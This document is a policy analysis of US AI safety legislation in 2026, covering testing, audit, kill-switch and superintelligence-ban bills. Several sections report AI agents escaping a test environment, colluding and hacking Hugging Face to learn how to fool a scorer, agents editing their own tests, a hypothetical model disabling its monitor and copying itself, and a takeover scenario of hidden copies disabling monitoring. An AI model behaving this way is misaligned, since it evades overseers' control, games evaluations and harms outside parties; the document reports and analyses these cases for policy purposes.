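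Critics also question whether the Energy Department should do the work. Senator Marsha Blackburn put a programme of the same name in a wider AI bill that she released as a draft in March 2026. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, a critique of that draft, the Foundation for American Innovation agrees that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier AI. But it finds it strange to create a separate programme, in 90 days and without extra money, when the Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Energy Department's long experience of classified work on nuclear weapons is a reason to involve it, but the department could not build a good testing programme in three months by taking staff from other projects.

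### Representative Sherman's research bill

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposes to fund research instead. His bill, described in his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would authorise federal grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent them. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

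Sherman is more explicit about his fears than Hawley and Blumenthal are. He worries that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives, and he deliberately leaves out what people might do with AI as a tool. S. 2938 covers loss of control alongside foreign weapons, infrastructure and jobs, so a senator can support it without sharing that worry.

Sherman's bill burdens companies much less. His description mentions no duty to hand over weights and no fine, and he speaks of spending "a few million" dollars. The lighter burden makes the bill easier to support but limits what researchers could learn, because a company could refuse to let them examine its best model.

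Some of the dangers on his list are also easier to measure than others. Testers can check whether a model copies itself to another computer, but scientists have no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could resist shutdown without being aware of anything. The programme would do better to concentrate on behaviour. Sherman also exaggerates in claiming that "virtually no research" is under way on preventing AI from developing its own goals, since safety researchers have studied the problem for years.

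The two bills could work together. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the government access to the systems but only 90 days to start testing them, while Sherman's grants could pay for better tests. Congress could begin with existing tests and replace them as research improved.

### The push for a vote

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had not moved by June 2026, according to LegisLetter. Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee there, became a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but predicted that the industry would resist.

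In September 2026 the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage computer infrastructure (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Those attacks are a good reason to test what AI agents can do to computer networks, but they are much weaker evidence that AI poses an extinction risk.

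The senators were probably promoting the same bill they had introduced a year earlier. Solender links to the original text and mentions no changes, though this does not rule out a revised draft. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. That uncertainty is a good reason to order tests, but he used the hearing to argue for making companies liable when their AI agents cause harm, and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world". Crowell & Moring list the AI Agent Accountability Act, a liability bill he has since written with the Democrat Chris Murphy.

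S. 2938 will expire in January unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats will chair the Commerce Committee from that month. AP lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals in Congress, so mandatory testing could also return as part of a larger bill.

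## The FRONTIER Act: audits and emergency orders

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government investigate whether AI could end humanity, whereas the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would immediately regulate developers to address a danger measured in deaths and dollars. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other members from each party. It would require safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

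The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two released on 4 June. They split it up because it covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to Science. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

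### A catastrophe that Congress can measure

The FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident on that scale in which a model gives help "that is not publicly available" with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", or evades the control of its developer or user. The bill adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that SB 53 covers. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a military AI system that escaped its operators' control during a lawful programme might not count.

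The bill never mentions extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. It mentions loss of control only as a kind of incident that developers must report.

Leaving extinction out of the bill lets people with very different fears support it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire", while Obernolte emphasised clear rules and American leadership. None of the six sponsors mentioned extinction. An agency could also defend a finding about 50 casualties in court more easily than one about extinction, because experts can estimate how many people a particular pathogen or an attack on a hospital network would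 hurt.

But the definition covers an existential risk only if the catastrophe would involve one of the three listed acts and happen in a single incident. An AI takeover that began with an escape would probably qualify. As under SB 53, a gradual handover of decisions to AI would not qualify, and neither would an AI agent killing sixty people in sixty unrelated incidents.

### Three sizes of developer

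The bill sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier must also meet all the duties of the tiers below it, as Rep. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report with each release and report safety incidents |
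| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

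The June draft put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill lowers that threshold, which brings in more of the companies that spend heavily before they earn much. But a start-up that raised $5 billion to build superintelligence and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, where it would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor. It would not have to publish a risk report unless it released a model.

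Another gap would grow over time because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

The safety frameworks resemble those in SB 53, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them, which would limit how little companies could promise. The incident reporting rules are also stricter than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", instead of 15 days, and a loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody. These rules would probably have required developers to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

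The bill doesn't define loss of control, though. One company might report every case in which an agent ignored an instruction, while another might report only a model that had escaped from the company's computers. The Under Secretary would need to define the term before anyone could learn much about the risk from the number of reports.

### Auditors who would have to weigh extinction

Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For very large developers, a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records and examine systems that the company used only internally. It would report at least every six months, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy.

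These judgements use a cost–benefit test, under which precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The definition of catastrophic risk treats 51 deaths and eight billion deaths alike, but the test requires auditors to distinguish between them, which brings the dispute about extinction back into the bill.

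Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $100 billion. The death of every American would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion at the usual federal value per life. An auditor who thinks the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would calculate an expected loss of $4.4 billion and approve the precautions, while an auditor who puts the chance at one in a thousand would calculate $4.4 trillion and reject them. Both would have applied the test correctly. The benefits and probabilities are invented, but the experts in the 2022 survey disagreed at least as much as these two auditors.

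The developer would choose its own IVO, so it would have a reason to hire the less worried one. The Under Secretary could limit this by examining each IVO's methods before licensing it, and could form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. A panel on loss of control might agree on a range of probabilities that every IVO had to consider, but then the government would be choosing among the experts after all.

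IVOs would have some reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would protect them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Presumably, few firms would accept the work without this protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them.

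An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do about each recommendation, and the IVO would then give an opinion on the plan. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether those rules would apply to developers or only to IVOs.

The Under Secretary's office would have many duties but little legal or financial support. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, lists duties that include writing several sets of rules within 180 days, reviewing all the developers' incident reports and licensing the IVOs. The bill creates the post in a definition and funds it only through registration fees. The June draft would have given oversight to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation,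 with $300 million over three years.

Verification would also start late. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around September, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. The first assessment might not arrive until early 2029. People who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 would have to rely on the emergency power, which has no such delay.

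### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that the risk was imminent. The Secretary would usually first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could issue the order without notice if there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days, and courts could block it during that period only on constitutional grounds.

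To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. A federal court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. If both use all their time, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A Secretary who misses that deadline cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

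An order could be narrow, such as a ban on running a model with internet access. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it. It probably would not bind someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded an open model.

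### A model that can evade oversight

Suppose an IVO tests a model that a very large developer uses internally to write software. In 12 of 300 trials, the model switches off the program that monitors it and copies itself to a simulated outside server. It is also very good at hacking. Nobody has seen it try to escape during ordinary work, and it has harmed no one.

The developer probably would not have to file an incident report, because the model did not actually escape and deceiving the developer counts as an incident only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". But if the IVO had earlier found the developer's precautions acceptable and then reversed that finding, it would have to send a new report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days.

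The test results must first show a catastrophic risk for the emergency power to apply. Evading control is on the bill's list, but the Secretary would also have to explain how an escape could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model's hacking ability makes that kind of harm plausible. A model that could evade oversight but do little else would probably not qualify.

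The risk must also be imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". Here "present" describes the risk, not the harm. A house with faulty wiring has a present risk of fire even if the fire doesn't start for ten years. On this reading, the Secretary could act on the audit immediately.

The company would argue that the harm itself has to be close, because otherwise every existing catastrophic risk would be imminent and the word would add nothing. Judges would decide between these readings for themselves, though they have often interpreted "imminent" flexibly in hazardous waste cases.

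The power probably applies in this example, because a model that escapes in 4% of trials and works every day could escape on any day. The case would be much weaker if the company kept the model on isolated computers and had no plans to use it.

The Secretary would not have to use the power. If the IVO thought the risk was imminent and the precautions inadequate, it would have 72 hours to refer the case, but the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. The President has called AI takeover a hoax, and a Secretary who agreed with him could leave the model running. A Secretary who disliked a company could also abuse the power by suspending its model for weeks on a preliminary determination.

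If the Secretary did act, she or he would most likely impose a temporary ban on running the model where it could reach outside computers. The developer could retrain the model until it stopped trying to escape, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the imminent risk had passed. But the danger would remain if the model had only learned to recognise the test.

### Whether an existential risk would look imminent in time

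An emergency order would be useful only before an AI system escaped, because it would bind companies and could do nothing about copies already running on computers around the world. Before an escape, the evidence would be mainly tests and forecasts. If courts required the harm itself to be close, the Secretary might not have clear power to act until it was too late.

The broader reading of "imminent" would avoid this problem but create another. A model might stay dangerous for years, but each final order lasts only 90 days. Suspending a model for two years would take about eight final orders, each with a new finding that the risk was still imminent. A judge might find the eighth finding much less convincing than the first, even if the model hadn't changed.

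Recursive self-improvement could leave even less time. Large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. If a company's AI systems went from helping its researchers to being impossible to stop in ten weeks, this could all happen between two summaries. An IVO with continuous access might notice sooner, but only the largest companies would have one.

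Congress could add a separate power for dangers that would be impossible to stop once they were close. It would allow only modest measures, such as isolating the model and testing it further.

The bill would also make this section the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders. But if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other official could do so on that ground unless another law expressly referred to the section. The restriction would cover only imminent risks, so an agency with other legal powers might have more freedom to act on distant ones.

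### The original preemption clause

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The July bill is narrower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong article, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" and notes that it would preempt state law on three functions. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the targets are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Unlike the draft, the bill has no sunset clause, so these limits on states would be permanent unless Congress changed the law.

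The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but the clause refers to "an AI model" of any size. A small model that specialised in designing viruses might need only a hundredth of that computing power. A state could not require the model's developer to hire an auditor for catastrophic risk, and the federal law would not require it either. However, the section's subheadings refer to "frontier AI", so a court might read the clause more narrowly.

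The clause would apparently leave some much stricter state laws in place. Read literally, it would stop California from requiring a safety report but not from requiring an off switch, because an off-switch requirement does not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. Companies could still argue in court that such a requirement conflicted with the federal law.

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter objecting to the draft's three-year freeze and warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. The clause in the July bill would give companies fewer subjects to argue about, but it would be permanent.

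### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text.

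A federal floor is hard to apply because one state law can be both stronger and weaker than the federal one. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, which he plans to bring back next year, would give companies 15 days to report an incident, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. The Utah bill would also let whistleblowers sue, and the July version has no whistleblower protection. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, Utah might lose both provisions or keep both. If they compared each provision separately, Utah would lose its reporting deadline and keep its whistleblower protection. The second result is more sensible, and Congress could require it. Otherwise, somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective", an issue Broadband Breakfast has raised about the floor.

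Industry has the most to lose from a federal floor. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a harmonised national approach, Keith reports, and companies would not get that if every state could add stricter rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. A floor suits a speculative risk fairly well, since a state could respond to new evidence without waiting for Congress, but it would give companies less reason to support the bill.

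The audits of self-improvement matter more for existential risk than anything else in the rewrite. Many people who expect a catastrophe soon think it will begin inside a company, as AI systems design more capable ones. An auditor could check how much of a new model's code AI systems wrote, who reviewed it, and whether anyone could stop the process. These checks do not require an estimate of the chance of extinction, and they relate much more closely to what pessimists fear than a count of 50 casualties does. The audits would work only if the auditor looked beyond formal approvals, because a researcher who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day has probably read few of them.

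### Critics and rival proposals

Some critics thought even the original draft was too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, challenged its preemption of state laws. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

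Trahan and Obernolte answered part of this criticism in July by narrowing the preemption clause. Subramanyam still called the result "not perfect" and only a first step. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the July bill, and Schruers's association was not among them.

AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, two days before the House draft and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic followed with a draft bill in October. The companies' support would make a bill easier to pass, but they also have an interest in a single federal standard that overrides stricter state laws.

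In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have a draft. Thune leads the Senate Republicans, and Democrats will need some Republican votes to pass most bills next year, so his support could matter more than stricter provisions. In the House, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline in November. Beyer also co-chairs a new bipartisan AI caucus of more than two dozen members, which plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of serious AI incidents for Congress.

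Support for the basic approach extends beyond AI companies and safety groups. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who worries about AI systems pursuing unintended goals, thinks large developers and safety advocates agree on disclosure and third-party audits, and that Congress could move quickly on both. Emergency powers and preemption will be harder to settle, and Trahan may have to do so without the Republican who helped her write the bill.

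## The AI Kill Switch Act: legislating after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require large AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk.

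### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the 198 unsolved ones.

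OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained the codes. Most were not looking for answers, because they had already worked out how to produce the correct codes. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

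OpenAI was slow to notice the attacks on Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Its security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack. OpenAI then stopped the tests, quarantined the model mainly responsible (an internal one it had never meant to release) and delayed some of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning when it tests models this capable.

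Other organisations disclosed similar events in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies. Anthropic had told its model Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The UK AI Security Institute published its own incident report in August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that all three organisations' incidents happened during evaluations, under conditions customers would not normally encounter. However, Axios (2026) describes an Australian case in which an ordinary booking request led an agent to hack a system.

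### What the attack shows about existential risk

The July attack shows that AI agents can act far outside their authorised scope for days and help each other do it, but not that they could resist all correction or would try to. OpenAI's first repair failed, because agents regained internet access on the day its timeline records the repair. But OpenAI mentions no resistance in its account of stopping the tests, and Scientific American reports that the disclosed damage was limited. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question matters more for existential risk than what the agents did to one company.

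Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the attack strengthens the case for worrying about a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited their own tests. She writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future agents will keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, disable the monitoring and bring in more capable models. If the company and then governments came to depend on those models, the agents could seize power. She expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months.

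Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks this is the wrong lesson. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the attack. She says that describing the models as having autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

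OpenAI's own findings support much of Khlaaf's criticism. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software used in the customer version of ChatGPT. But bad engineering doesn't explain why the agents cheated so persistently, and other companies may be careless too. Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Her scenario also requires agents with lasting goals, whereas the July agents were pursuing a better test score.

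The attack should probably change estimates of existential risk only modestly. Pessimists expect misaligned AI to cheat recklessly, but sceptics may expect the same from a badly supervised program trained to get high scores. If, to take an invented ratio, the attack was one and a half times as likely in a world where future systems will escape human control as in one where they will not, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 1% to about 1.5%, and an estimate of 50% to 60%. A model that kept running after engineers had tried everything to stop it would justify a much larger change.

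### Who the bill covers and what it requires

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product containing one. It must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the system, so a cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's model would qualify. Because of the revenue condition, the bill would not cover a start-up that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing.

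The computing threshold is in dollars, so if computing prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could tighten them, whereas under the FRONTIER Act only Congress could lower the computing threshold.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says companies would also have to be able to "throttle", or slow, their systems. But under the bill's text, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier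 version.

The bill does not explicitly require companies to prove that their off switches work. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a company whose switch failed in an emergency could escape a penalty by repairing it within that period. Congress could remove this exception for shutdown failures and require regular drills.

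Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The bill exempts the non-public information in these reports from public records laws, so outside researchers might learn little from them.

### What triggers a shutdown order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of these four would be enough:

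| Covered incident | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No |
| Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

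The Secretary can therefore have a model shut down only after an incident, but the incident need not have harmed anyone. For example, the Secretary could act if a model hid its actions from a monitor during ordinary work.

Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill grants. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, evidence of a "credible risk" matters only to the gradual measures that companies might be required to have ready. A model's test results alone, however alarming, would not allow the Secretary to issue an order.

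Requiring an incident helps when experts disagree, because officials and judges can ask whether something happened instead of choosing between forecasts. But some qualifying incidents could be trivial. The examples of loss of control include a system "altering operational rules" without permission, which might cover an AI customer service agent that raised a shop's refund limit. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

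A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend the order. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Unlike emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, these orders would have no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or the court reversed it.

### Whether the July attack would count

The Act covers the four kinds of incident only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no covered incident to report and that the Secretary had no power to act.

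The department could reply that a break-in at a real company was outside the test, even though the agents began inside it. This is the better reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays within the test environment. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters were presumably not thinking of this case. Lieu's office still says the bill addresses the problems the attack caused.

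An off switch would also have made little difference in July, because OpenAI could already stop the agents but did not realise it needed to. The bill does not require companies to monitor their systems. In Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus recommends compulsory standards that include monitoring, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The guidelines under that bill could help companies notice when to use the switch.

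### Copied and openly released models

A company can switch off only the copies of an AI model that it controls. When it releases the model's weights for anyone to download, other people can run the model on their own computers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes an open letter, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, which concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". If 10,000 people downloaded a model before an incident, a shutdown order to its developer would not stop their copies.

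The bill does not explain how the shutdown duty would apply to an open model. If a company had to be able to stop every copy, it could not comply after releasing the weights, so the duty would in effect ban large covered companies from releasing their biggest models. If it had to stop only the copies it runs itself, it could comply easily, but the danger from other copies would remain. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, and so might choose between these readings. In CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited hacks by "closed-weight models" as the reason for urgency, which suggests he was not mainly trying to stop open releases.

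An AI system could also copy itself. In July the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have "pulled the plug", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) puts it. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* asks OpenAI to prove that no copy escaped, though it calls an escape unlikely.

The bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which would let the Secretary act before the system copied them elsewhere. However, a 15-day reporting deadline is far too long to prevent copying, because a system could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The company would have to act on its own, but the bill does not require it to stop a model without an order.

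### The scenarios that worry experts most

A shutdown duty would help most with a system that misbehaved openly while still on its developer's computers. In Cotra's scenario, the company would not know about the hidden copies, so it might switch off only the systems it knew about. The bill lists concealment as an incident, but someone would have to discover it first.

The duty would help less against misuse. If a company noticed a terrorist using its model to make a weapon, it could suspend his account. But if the model wasn't hiding anything or pursuing a goal of its own, the Secretary might have no power to issue an order until the weapon had killed ten people.

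If people gradually handed control to AI, they might come to depend on it too heavily to use the switch. Under the bill's most relevant provision, a small one, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on an AI system to a backup or an earlier version. A firm requirement to maintain and test such backups would reduce this risk more than the off switch would.

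### Why people who disagree about extinction can support it

Supporters of the bill give very different reasons. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, calls it "a great step in the right direction" but wants further action on the risk of human extinction. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects companies with good controls to release products sooner.

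Someone who agreed with Khlaaf could also support the shutdown duty as ordinary engineering. Factories have emergency stop buttons because machines fail, and installing one doesn't require believing that a machine wants to hurt people. A company that runs its models on its own servers can presumably meet much of the duty cheaply, so even a small chance of needing the switch could justify the cost.

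People who think accidents are inevitable have another reason to legislate after an incident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the July attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread to about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to a national emergency response team within weeks, although a wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build. The article favours learning to respond to accidents over banning whole categories of experiment. Incident reports and emergency orders fit that approach fairly well, but the approach works only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

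The emergency power is harder to agree on than the shutdown duty. A pessimist may want the Secretary to shut down a model after its first deception, while a sceptic may worry about hospitals and businesses losing a useful service because of a bug. Foreign customers may also dislike relying on systems that Washington can turn off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Congress could pass the shutdown duty on its own and settle the emergency power later, but the government would then have to rely on companies to use their switches.

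## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human ability or could destroy humanity, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let the government stop a system after it had misbehaved. Sceptics can support audits or an off switch for other reasons, but it is hard to support this bill without believing that the existential risk is real.

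### What the bill would prohibit

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' press release, which defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. An AI qualifies if it either surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or is powerful enough to "destroy or disempower humanity", for example by overthrowing the federal government. The bill therefore covers disempowerment as well as extinction, unlike the 2022 study law.

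The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that acquiring or distributing such a system would also be illegal. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the ban would cover owning or funding one, which would make investors liable as well as engineers.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities its drafters regard as warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

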